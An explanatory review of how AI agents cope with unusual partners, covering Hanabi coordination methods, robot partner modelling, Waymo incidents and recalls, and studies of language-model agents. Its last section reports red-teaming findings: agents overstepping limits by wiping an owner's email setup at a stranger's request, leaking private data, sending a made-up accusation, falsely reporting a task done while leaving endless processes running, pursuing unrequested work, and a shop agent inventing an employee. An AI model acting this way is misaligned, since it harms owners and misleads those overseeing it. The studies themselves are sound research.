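Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 9.15 points, even though players kept the points they had earned when they lost all three lives, which happened in 85 percent of the games. The same agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so an agent that plays well with others trained the same way may still play poorly with people.

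### Other-Play: practice without shared labels

A game with ten levers illustrates Other-Play, the remedy that Hu and colleagues proposed. Two strangers each pull one lever. Nine of the levers score 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth scores 0.9. An agent trained through self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers, since that is the best choice when its partner is a copy. But nothing distinguishes the nine levers, so a separately trained partner will have settled on the same one only a ninth of the time, for an average of 0.11 points. Two strangers who both reason this way should pull the 0.9 lever, the only one they can both single out.

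Other-Play gets an agent to make this choice by changing how it practices:

1. The researchers list the game's symmetries, which are the ways of swapping labels that leave the game itself unchanged. In Hanabi, they used every reordering of the five colors.
2. At the start of each practice game, each player receives its own random relabeling. What one player sees as blue, the other may see as red.
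3. The agents play, and the learning algorithm adjusts them as it would in ordinary self-play.

If $J$ is the expected score and $\phi$ a relabeling drawn at random from the set $\Phi$, training looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy. A code in which "blue" means "discard your first card" now fails during practice, because the partner may see the hint as "red."

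In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also had to learn to predict which of their cards were playable. The board game players also did better with an Other-Play agent than with a self-play agent, averaging 15.75 points and losing all their lives in 45 percent of games. On the same 20 decks, the Other-Play agent's teams beat the self-play agent's teams 15 times, tied twice and lost three times.

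Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. One agent learned to use any color hint to mean "play your fifth card," and Other-Play doesn't remove this code because it works the same when the colors are reordered. Researchers also have to supply the symmetries. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), a program learns them, including some that go beyond relabeling, and the resulting agents scored about 23.6 in Hanabi with transformed versions of their partners. In the new kitchen with the recipe button, Other-Play raised the average score with strangers to only 4 points.

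### Off-Belief Learning: taking a hint at its word

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, take a different approach and control what an agent may infer from its partner's past actions. The method begins with a fixed policy $\pi_0$, for example one that picks legal moves at random. A neural network learns to estimate the agent's hidden cards on the assumption that $\pi_0$ chose every move so far. At each step of training, the program draws a possible hand from this estimate and simulates the next few moves from there, with both players using the new policy, $\pi_1$. The agent learns from the simulated result. So it values each situation as

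$$V(x) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid x, \pi_0)\; V_1(s),$$

where $x$ is what the player has seen and done, $s$ runs over the possible true states of the game, $P$ is how likely each state would be if $\pi_0$ had made all the moves so far, and $V_1(s)$ is the expected score from then on if both players use $\pi_1$. The past counts as random and the future as sensible.

Suppose the green stack is empty, so the next green card played must be a 1. The partner hints "green," identifying one card in the agent's hand, and the agent sees no other green cards. The deck has ten green cards: three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5.

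On the literal reading, a random partner would have been as likely to point out a green 5 as a green 1. All ten cards remain equally likely, so this one has a 3 in 10 chance of being playable. The agent keeps the card and waits to learn its number.

An agent that reads the hint conventionally assumes its partner names a color only when the card is playable. Such a partner would never give this hint about a 2, 3, 4 or 5, so the agent uses Bayes' rule to eliminate those seven cards and plays the hinted card, certain that it is playable.

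The conventional agent loses a life seven times in ten if its partner only meant that the card was green, and the literal agent wastes a good hint if its partner meant "play this." If the agent thinks there is an even chance, after hearing the hint, that its partner follows the convention, playing the card will succeed with probability $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.65$.

Off-Belief Learning also changes the signals that an agent sends. In a small test game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob guesses which it is. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. Self-play agents made up a code for the light, which worked about half the time with strangers. The Off-Belief agents gave up the 5 points and scored 5 with every partner.

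Researchers can repeat the procedure, using the finished policy as the new $\pi_0$. A level 2 agent interprets its partner's moves as if a sensible literal player had made them, level 3 builds on level 2, and so on. Hu and colleagues proved that each starting policy leads to a single result, so in principle two laboratories that never speak to each other would train the same agent. They compared the methods in Hanabi, including with a network that imitates people's online games:

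| Training method | With itself | With a separately trained copy | With the imitation of human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents used different network designs, so their row is only roughly comparable. Because level 1 reads past moves literally, it scores about three points lower than level 4 when each plays with its own kind. But when paired with the imitation of human play, level 1 scores far higher than Other-Play. Level 4 scores higher still, which suggests that people expect a partner to read something into their hints.

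### How much people read into a hint

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how far Hanabi players depart from literal readings. For each card played, they calculated the exact probability $\hat{p}_i$ that it would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The convention gap over $N$ plays is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i,$$

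where $y_i$ is 1 if the card failed and 0 if it didn't. In 425 online games, pairs of people played cards that should have failed 31.4 percent of the time. Only 5.3 percent did, a gap of 26.2 percentage points. People playing with AI partners had a gap of 16.4 points. Pairs of simple rule-based AI agents had a gap of −0.6 points, mostly because they rarely took risks: 82 percent of the cards they played were certain to succeed on a literal reading.

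An agent that reads everything literally would misjudge many of the chances people give it. When people in human pairs played a card, the card in their hand that looked safest on a literal reading would have failed 15.6 percent of the time, about three times as often as the card they chose.

Sometimes the literal content of a hint points to the wrong card. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) looked at plays people made right after a color hint about one card, when they played a different card that no hint had ever pointed to. On a literal reading, 69.6 percent of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7 percent did. The pattern matches a convention called the finesse, in which a hint about one card means the partner should play another from an agreed position. Even level 5 of Off-Belief Learning almost never made this play, although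 it outscored the average human pair by more than five points, so understanding people's conventions is a separate skill from playing well.

A literal agent's own hints can also mislead people. In the human-AI games that Fukushima and colleagues analyzed, two of the three AI partners, Full and Intentional, chose hints by considering what the person would do next. The third, Outer, gave informative hints without considering this. People took about the same literal risk with all three, between 38 and 41 percent, but the cards they played failed 14.4 percent of the time with Full, 17.6 percent with Intentional and 34.4 percent with Outer. Outer's hints ruled out the most possibilities across the whole hand, but they pointed to playable cards less often, and people apparently treated a hint as a suggestion to play.

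People may also have expected conventions that the AI partners did not share. When people played cards that no hint had pointed to, the cards failed 84.3 percent of the time with AI partners, compared with 22.3 percent in human pairs. The literal calculation predicted 72.2 percent with AI partners. Alternatively, the AI partners may have tended to point out playable cards, which would make the remaining cards less likely to be playable. These failure rates cannot distinguish the two explanations, because they show that a partner's choices carried extra information but not how the player used it.

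The human pairs came from a website whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so the gap would probably be smaller among casual players. The literal reading is therefore a better guess when an agent plays with a stranger than with a regular, and it becomes less reliable the longer the agent plays with people who share a system.

### A partner who won't and a partner who can't

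A partner may also leave a job undone, and the agent then has to work out whether they are unwilling or unable to do it. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot whose human partner leaves the robot to carry a bulky object or keeps avoiding one part of the home. The person might be deliberately dividing the work, or might be unable to do that part. The robot should plan to do the job every time if the person can't, but someone who chose not to do it today may do it tomorrow.

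The method of Tisnikar and colleagues relies on the fact that a person's inabilities persist from one task to the next, while a strategy may suit only one task. It describes a partner as a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as "can pick things up in the study." After a task, the program draws 500 possible lists. It simulates how the pair would have done the task if each list were correct, and keeps the lists whose simulations resemble what happened. An ability counts as present if more than half of the kept lists mark it "yes." The program plans the next task using this estimate and keeps refining the estimate.

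After five tasks in a simulated household, the program had correctly judged nearly all of its simulated partner's 20 abilities. At first, the partner had to overrule about three quarters of the robot's choices. By the end, that share had fallen below 30 percent for a mostly able partner and below 5 percent for one with many limitations.

A version of the cooking game Overcooked was harder for the program. It assigned fewer impossible jobs to its simulated partner, but for two of the three types of partner it needed correcting about as often as before. A meal can be made in several good ways, and knowing what a partner can't do rules out some of them but doesn't show which of the others the partner will choose.

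Real people's abilities were even harder to infer. The researchers recorded 225 rounds by 15 participants, each with certain actions switched off. The basic method assumes that a partner follows the single best plan for their abilities, much as Carroll's self-play agents did, and it rarely found a simulated run that resembled what a person had done. A revised version compares each list of abilities with up to 50 varied plans. It cut the average share of abilities it got wrong from 49 to 29 percent, 75 to 39 percent, and 46 to 27 percent for the three types of partner. That is a large improvement, but two of those types lacked exactly three of the ten abilities, so a program that assumed they could do everything would have been wrong about 30 percent of the abilities.

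The method also cannot represent a partner who is able but consistently unwilling. Someone who refuses to touch a knife in any kitchen leaves the same record as someone who can't use one. The robot can plan around either, but it would have to ask to find out which it is working with.

Agents can also learn to track a partner's abilities without a dedicated program, if doing so helps them. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained Overcooked agents with partners who differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agents had a memory and could choose which of the two jobs the partner did. They learned to assign jobs according to each partner's strengths, even when the partner's speeds were not among those seen in training, and the researchers could read a partner's speed at each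 job from the agent's memory. When the agents could not choose their partner's job, their memory held much less of this information.

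## How do driverless cars respond when people act oddly around them?

A driverless car has to give way in a standoff, because bumping into people until they move, as the self-play agents did in the looping kitchen, could kill someone. Anyone willing to stand in the road can therefore hold it there. A car can also try to predict what people will do and drive only where they won't be, but people might do almost anything, and a car that allows for all of it may never move.

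### The crosswalk game

Urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball analyzed the first problem in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). He treats a car and a pedestrian arriving at the same crosswalk as players in a game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Each player prefers to go first but would much rather wait than collide. The numbers in the table are made up, and each pair lists the car's payoff first.

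| | Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car keeps going** | −100, −1,000 | 1, 0 |
| **Car yields** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

This game has two equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice: either the car goes and the pedestrian waits, or the pedestrian goes and the car yields. With a human driver, the pedestrian has to allow for someone who is drunk, in a hurry or looking at a phone. If $q$ is the chance that the driver fails to stop, stepping out is worth it only when

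$$(1-q)\times 1 - q \times 1000 > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q < \tfrac{1}{1001}.$$

So a pedestrian who thinks one driver in 500 won't stop should wait. If a driverless car stops reliably, $q$ falls below the threshold and the pedestrian's best response is always to step out.

Millard-Ball expected pedestrians to cross with impunity once they understood this. He thought it would slow driverless cars in cities and perhaps put off buyers, but could also make city neighborhoods better for walking. On this view, the car is working properly when people walk in front of it, and its passengers lose time that pedestrians gain.

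*Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, is much more pessimistic. It predicts that cyclists and delivery drivers will learn the same habit, and that the delays will spread to buses and ambulances. It favors treating the behavior as shameful, as people now treat smoking in restaurants, over tolerating the delays, fining people with the help of the cars' cameras, or giving driverless cars their own lanes. The article is an opinion piece without measurements, and its forecast of gridlock assumes that people will step into traffic far more often than they need to cross a street.

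In the payoff table, a pedestrian gains nothing by standing in the road once the car has stopped. The table therefore explains why people cross when they shouldn't, but not why some people block a car for fun or in protest, because their reward is the car's delay.

### Why a careful planner freezes

Trautman and Krause (2010) called the second problem the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*, a paper about robots moving through crowds of pedestrians. Someone who walks at 1.4 meters per second could be anywhere within 1.4 meters of their starting point after one second, and anywhere within 7 meters after five. The area where they might be grows with the square of the time, from about 6 square meters to about 154. With half a dozen people nearby, these areas soon cover every way forward, so a planner that refuses to enter them stops, even though a clear path usually exists.

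Trautman and Krause argued that reducing uncertainty about each person would do little to solve the problem. When a row of people walks toward a robot shoulder to shoulder, the robot has no gap to aim for, even if it knows exactly where everyone intends to walk. People get through crowds like this because everyone shifts a little to make room, and a robot that predicts each person separately cannot anticipate that.

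Their solution was to predict the robot's path and the people's paths together:

$$p(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n) \;\propto\; \psi(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n)\; p(f_R)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(f_i).$$

Here $f_R$ is the robot's path, $f_1$ to $f_n$ are the paths of the $n$ people, and $p(f_i)$ is how likely each path would be if nobody else were around. The factor $\psi$ is close to zero for any combination in which two paths nearly touch. In the remaining combinations, every path bends slightly, including the robot's, and the robot follows its path from a likely combination. Trautman and Krause tested the method on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, where it did about as well as the pedestrians or better. But people in a recording can't react to a robot, so the test could not show whether they would make room for one.

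The frozen robot plans for the worst that people could do, like the zero-sum agent in Carroll and colleagues' small games, but on a street this guarantees it no more reward than standing still. Like the kitchen agents, Trautman and Krause's robot assumes that others will cooperate, so its plan can fail when someone deliberately refuses to move. A car therefore has to expect that people will usually make room, but still be able to stop when they don't.

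### Fifty taxis on a dead-end street

At dusk one day in July 2025, 50 people gathered on what the organizer, programmer Riley Walz, called San Francisco's longest dead-end street. They all ordered a car at once from Waymo, the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, and nobody got in. According to SFist (2025), people cheered as new cars arrived. Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee and eventually switched off rides within two blocks until the morning.

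Walz made the prank public in October and called it the world's first "Waymo DDoS," after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a website with requests so that nobody else can use it. He thought Waymo had "handled this well," and supposed the rush of orders wasn't much different from the one at the end of a big concert.

Waymo's response seems proportionate. The company didn't need to know why 50 people wanted taxis on a dead-end street. The fee fell only on people who had ordered a car and not taken it, and it was small enough to be fair to someone who had missed a ride by accident. The suspension stopped the pileup from growing and affected only two blocks. It mainly inconvenienced neighbors who wanted a ride that night. Its overnight length is most open to question, since the crowd had probably gone home long before morning, but reopening at ten in the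 evening would have encouraged people to do it again.

The response is less convincing as a deterrent. The 50 fees came to $250, a low price for shutting down a taxi service around an address of one's choice for a night. *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered* (Hong, 2026) presents the prank as a security problem and quotes Louay Abdelkader, a product director at QNX, who warns that people with worse intentions could use AI to find and exploit weaknesses much faster. But nobody at the dead end broke into anything, so stronger computer security would not have helped. It would have helped to limit how many cars the dispatcher sends to a street, based on how many can turn around there. The same limit would also work for a concert, so nobody would need to distinguish a prank from real demand.

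### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On a Saturday in December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) described videos in which some Waymo cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking and did not cross, while others stopped in the middle of an intersection and drivers swerved around them.

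The cars had a rule to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a human to confirm its choice. This is a form of escalation, which means passing a decision to a human or another system with more authority or information. Waymo had set up these checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. That Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers in streets already jammed. Waymo then paused the service and had its cars pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in waves.

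Simple arithmetic shows how a team that normally has time to spare can fall behind so fast. Suppose there are $N$ cars, each car asks for help $\lambda$ times an hour, each answer takes $\tau$ hours, and $k$ people are answering. They can keep up only if

$$N\lambda\tau < k.$$

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every ten hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That makes 100 requests an hour, or 50 minutes of work, so a team of ten would be idle most of the time. If an outage makes each car request help three times an hour, the team receives 3,000 requests an hour and can answer 1,200, so the line grows by 1,800 an hour. After one hour, a car that has just stopped will wait 90 minutes. Waymo did not publish how many requests it received or how long cars waited, so outsiders can't tell what share of the 7,000 crossings went badly.

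Companies usually decide how many people they need to answer cars' requests for help by assuming that cars run into trouble independently. If the average is 100 requests an hour and each has a separate cause, an hour with more than 130 will be very rare. But a power cut gives a thousand cars the same problem in the same minute, and so would a parade, a flood or a prank that catches on. The stopped cars can also lead to more requests, because a street full of stationary taxis is an unusual scene for the next car that arrives.

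Some of the cars were also blocking each other, according to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. Remote helpers who handle each car separately may struggle to do that, even if they answer quickly.

The requests also had nearly the same answer. Somebody who knew that the power was out could have told every car at once to treat dark signals as four-way stops without asking. Waymo's remedy is similar. It began giving the whole fleet information about regional outages so that the cars could cross "more decisively." This should help in the next power cut, but it will help less in an event where nobody has yet realized that the requests share a cause.

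### When the odd behavior carries authority

Police directed traffic by hand at many intersections during the outage. When an officer waves cars through a red light, drivers have to do something that would otherwise be illegal. Driverless cars usually have to handle odd behavior that the rules merely allow, but an officer's signals override the rules.

In November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, over how its cars handled people acting oddly around them. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In a recall of this kind, the cars usually stay on the road and get new software or a new restriction.

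The first recall concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. Cars had stopped for an officer's hand signal but had not always stayed stopped. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) traces the recall to a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. A human driver knows that an order to stop still holds when a truck passes in front of the officer. The car may have followed the order only while it could see the officer, although the published accounts don't explain the fault in that detail. Waymo had finished updating the software by November 6, before it filed the recall.

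The second recall concerned closed freeway lanes and came after an earlier fix had failed. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars were driving into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists two possible causes of the defect: the car failed to recognize the construction zone, or it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards." In the second case, the software gave so much weight to avoiding another hazard that the car could enter a closed lane at speed.

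Freeway service resumed later in the year, and the problems recurred. Rivers counts eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes the two that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) singled out. On November 5, three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break.

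In a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that a crew can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder to get around the police cars, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him too, but he slowed down and stayed behind the officers. That was the right response whether the cause was a crash, debris or a chase, so he didn't need to know which it was. The same response would have delayed the Waymo's passenger by only a few minutes.

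On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. The ban covers both its deployment and driverless-testing permits, MyNewsLA reports in *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The department called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety." Before it lifts the ban, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, though it still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

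The freeway ban seems justified, even though nobody had been hurt in the closed lanes and Waymo has a good crash record. Road workers stand in a closed lane because they believe that no car will come down it, and Waymo had already had one chance to fix the problem. The ban also leaves most of the service running. Waymo still had no other remedy when it filed the closed-lane recall, so the restriction is for now the only thing known to work.

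Obeying gestures is risky because, as Hogan points out, the person waving a car through a red light might not be a police officer. The car can't check a badge. Anthropic has Claude accept unverified messages more readily when they ask for more caution, and that rule would carry over fairly well to traffic. Stopping for a stranger's raised hand usually delays a car by a few seconds, but running a red light because a stranger waved it through could kill someone.

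### People who block cars on purpose

The law treats ways of delaying a car quite differently. The table shows the law in California, where most of these incidents took place.

| What the person does | Position in California |
|---|---|
| Crosses away from a crosswalk when no car is dangerously close | Police may not stop or cite the person for it |
| Steps suddenly in front of a car that is too close to stop safely | An offense, even in a crosswalk |
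| Stops in a crosswalk and delays traffic unnecessarily | An offense |
| Orders a driverless taxi and doesn't get in | No offense in itself; Waymo charged $5 |
| Puts a traffic cone on a car's hood | Probably an offense, since state law forbids willfully tampering with a vehicle |
| Punches the windows or tries to force the doors | A crime |

The first row dates from 2023, and Changing Lanes lists Virginia, Denver and New York City among the other places that have decriminalized jaywalking. The third row applies to the woman who stops halfway over a crossing and stays there. She is breaking the law if she is on a dare, but not if she is protecting a child behind the taxi's bumper, because then her delay is necessary. Whether her behavior is permitted can therefore depend on her reason for stopping, which the car cannot detect.

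Protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods. In July 2023, shortly before a state commission voted on expanding driverless taxi services in the city, a group called Safe Street Rebel published a video showing that this worked on cars from Waymo and its rival Cruise. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, reports that the group told people to place the cone gently and make sure the car was empty. This presumably worked because a cone normally marks a place where a car shouldn't drive, and a cone on the hood is always straight ahead. The cameras detected the cone correctly, so nobody had to interfere with the sensors.

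The protesters complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles. They had some support from the city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, whose department had logged 66 incidents since May 2022, including cars that ran over fire hoses and blocked engines. Cruise replied that obstructing its cars could also cause congestion. A car that cannot move until someone removes a cone does block traffic, but an empty car that waits for help does little harm compared with one that drives off with an unexplained object on its hood.

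Waiting can be frightening for passengers. SFist reports that in San Francisco in January 2026, a man punched the windows of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two friends and screamed at them for giving money to a robot. When they called Waymo's support line, staff told them to stay in the car. The passengers could not drive the car themselves, and Waymo did not take control remotely. After six minutes, the man moved far enough away for the car to drive off. Fulop told The New York Times, "This can't be the policy to be trapped there," and stopped using Waymo at night.

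Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a rider in Los Angeles, drew a different conclusion from a similar experience. Five people on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo, banged on the windows and tried to open the doors. He said he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, because the car's cameras were recording and a driver might have panicked and pressed him to hand over his phone or wallet. Passengers aren't always worse off in a car that stays put, though two accounts are too few to show how most passengers feel.

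Fulop's complaint is serious. A taxi driver under attack might edge forward or back away, and a car that can be relied on not to do so gives an attacker control over the people inside. But a rule that let the car push through would apply to everyone who stands in front of it, including people who are drunk, confused or trying to help. The software would have to distinguish attackers from people who often behave the same way, and with thousands of cars on the road, even a low error rate would mean running into innocent people. It would also have to avoid bystanders, and in Fulop's case a crowd had gathered. A two-ton car can kill someone in a second, while locked doors usually protect passengers from an attacker on foot for a while.

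There is a strong case for never driving into a person, but the car can still act to protect its passenger. It can leave as soon as there is space, as Fulop's did, and it could look for that space behind it as well as in front. People can help too. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with the state later that January, describes an on-screen prompt for riders who urgently need support, a way for riders to sound the horn, and a tool that lets support staff arrange another car after an interrupted trip. None of these gets a trapped passenger out of danger quickly. A faster link to the police would do more for someone in Fulop's position, since officers reached him only after the car had left.

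### Cars that yield less

After the December outage, Waymo changed its software so that its cars would hesitate less at intersections with dark traffic signals. Early in 2026, SFist observed that the cars drove more aggressively and more like humans than when they first appeared in the city, though they were still very cautious near crosswalks when pedestrians were around.

In the crosswalk game, a more assertive car can get pedestrians to yield more often without hitting anyone. The pedestrian decides based on how likely she thinks the car is to stop, and a car that creeps forward or brakes late can make her less sure it will, even if its real chance of failing to stop stays near zero. This bluff works only until people test it, as the man who jumped out in front of the Cybercab did. Having the car actually fail to stop some of the time would be indefensible. Waymo told the state in the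 same filing that it provides more than 450,000 driverless trips a week. If someone stepped out once per trip and its cars failed to stop one time in a thousand, about the threshold in the table of payoffs, they would hit 450 people a week.

School buses show what can go wrong when a car moves off too readily. In December 2025, Waymo recalled cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights but then drove on while the lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) adds that Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles. That design may make a car more likely to move when it should wait, although the school bus problem began before the outage update, so the update can't have caused it. The recall fix does not seem to have been enough. In November 2026, Claims Journal reported that NHTSA was investigating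 whether the fix had failed, and that most of the violations had come after Waymo released it.

Other evidence is harder to connect to the change in driving style. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found hundreds of alleged incidents, including cars failing to yield to pedestrians and obstructing emergency crews. Waymo replied that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. The cars were too bold in some incidents and too hesitant in others. Without counts from before and after the software changes, we can't tell whether assertive driving has made pedestrians less safe.

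Waymo's crash figures aren't enough to answer that question either. The company says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injuries. This is good evidence that the cars are safer than people overall, but it compares them with human drivers, not with their own more cautious earlier versions. The figures also leave out incidents in which a taxi blocks an ambulance or enters a closed lane without hitting anyone. Records of near misses would be more useful for judging a change in how readily the cars yield. Arizona lawmakers proposed requiring companies to report near misses, but the bill failed.

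## How do language-model agents respond to odd requests and odd counterparts?

When someone acts oddly in front of a driverless car, the car can usually brake while it gathers more information. A language-model agent mostly encounters odd behavior in messages, and developers train its model to be helpful, which generally means doing what the sender asks. The agent therefore tends to answer an odd request, and sometimes act on it, before anyone has asked what the request is for.

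### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers talked with six agents and tried to find their faults. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual computer, with an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and notes that it kept from one conversation to the next. It could also run commands and rewrite its own instructions. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and held authority over it. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

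Shapira and colleagues showed that certain failures happen but did not try to estimate how often. They did not report every attempt that an agent withstood, so comparing the number of reported failures with the number of reported successes would be pointless.

In one case, a researcher who was not Ash's owner asked it to keep secret an invented password that she had sent by email. Ash agreed. When it let slip that the secret existed, she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for that, but she kept pressing, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved, Ash checked with her once more, and then it wiped the setup. Ash's owner had to reinstall the setup by hand. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, because Ash had destroyed only its own access.

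Asking for confirmation before a drastic action is a good habit, but Ash asked the researcher, who had nothing to lose, instead of the owner, whose email it was about to disable. As Shapira and colleagues point out, it could also have suggested that she change the password.

The next day the owner asked Ash to write up what it had been doing, and it posted a long account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The charge was wrong because the researcher had given Ash the password herself and asked it to delete the email. The other agent had apparently read an odd story and mistaken it for a crime. The listing did no known harm, but agents can spread mistakes about people in the same way. In a later test, Ash emailed its contacts an urgent, made-up accusation against a man because it thought the request came from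 its owner.

The agents Doug and Mira did many small jobs for people who had no connection with their owner and gave no reason, such as creating files, moving them, or finding a way to put a picture on the web. Most of these favors used only a little of the owner's computing time, and a friendly receptionist might have done some of them. But the agents mostly judged a request by whether it looked harmful. Ash gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. An agent refused to reveal a Social Security number, then handed over the whole email that contained it. When someone asked Doug to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug became suspicious and refused, but gave away the owner's private email address.

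The researchers also tried to draw agents into endless tasks. They got the idea from a false alarm in which an owner saw two agents replying to each other without pause, panicked and shut one down, although a person had been prompting them every few messages. In the deliberate tests, Ash did well when someone asked it to watch its files until they stopped changing, checking for about three minutes and then finishing. For another monitoring task, it started two background programs that would run forever, then reported success. While comparing notes with Ash in a shared channel, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for a twin's and began posting its code for comparison, but it cleared up the confusion within about six minutes.

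A researcher then told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments companies use to bill for a model's work, which would cost less than a dollar at a few dollars per million tokens. More worryingly, neither agent asked whether anyone still wanted the conversation, and they had begun designing an agent-coordination system that nobody had requested.

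An agent under pressure could also go too far in making amends. Ash had named six researchers in a public post without asking them. One of them complained, with good reason, and Ash offered to remove his name. He rejected this and later offers as too little. Ash deleted the researchers' details from its notes and eventually agreed to leave the chat server, after which it refused to answer people who had no part in the dispute. However, it refused to erase its memory file completely. The owner ended the matter by telling Ash that the server was Ash's own, and Ash immediately agreed to stay.

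The agents handled other odd requests well. One refused to send an email under a false sender's name, even though a researcher insisted the exercise was harmless. Jarvis, which had given away private emails, refused to alter them. When Mira couldn't download a research paper, Doug shared what had worked on its own computer, and they tried alternatives until they found a working link.

A researcher asked both Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. They noticed the difference while sharing summaries of their recent work, and Doug warned that the requests looked like probing. Mira then asked their owner which of them had made the better judgment.

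### A shop for customers who joked and haggled

In 2025, Anthropic and the AI evaluation firm Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave.

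One customer asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others joined in. Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers also talked it into discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. An employee questioned the 25 percent staff discount, since staff were 99 percent of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

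Claudius also passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. It said only that it would keep the request in mind. Customers could not talk it into everything, though. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for help making harmful substances.

Claudius sometimes behaved oddly itself. It invented a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another supplier. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after noticing that the date was April 1 and inventing a meeting in which security had explained everything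 as a joke. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

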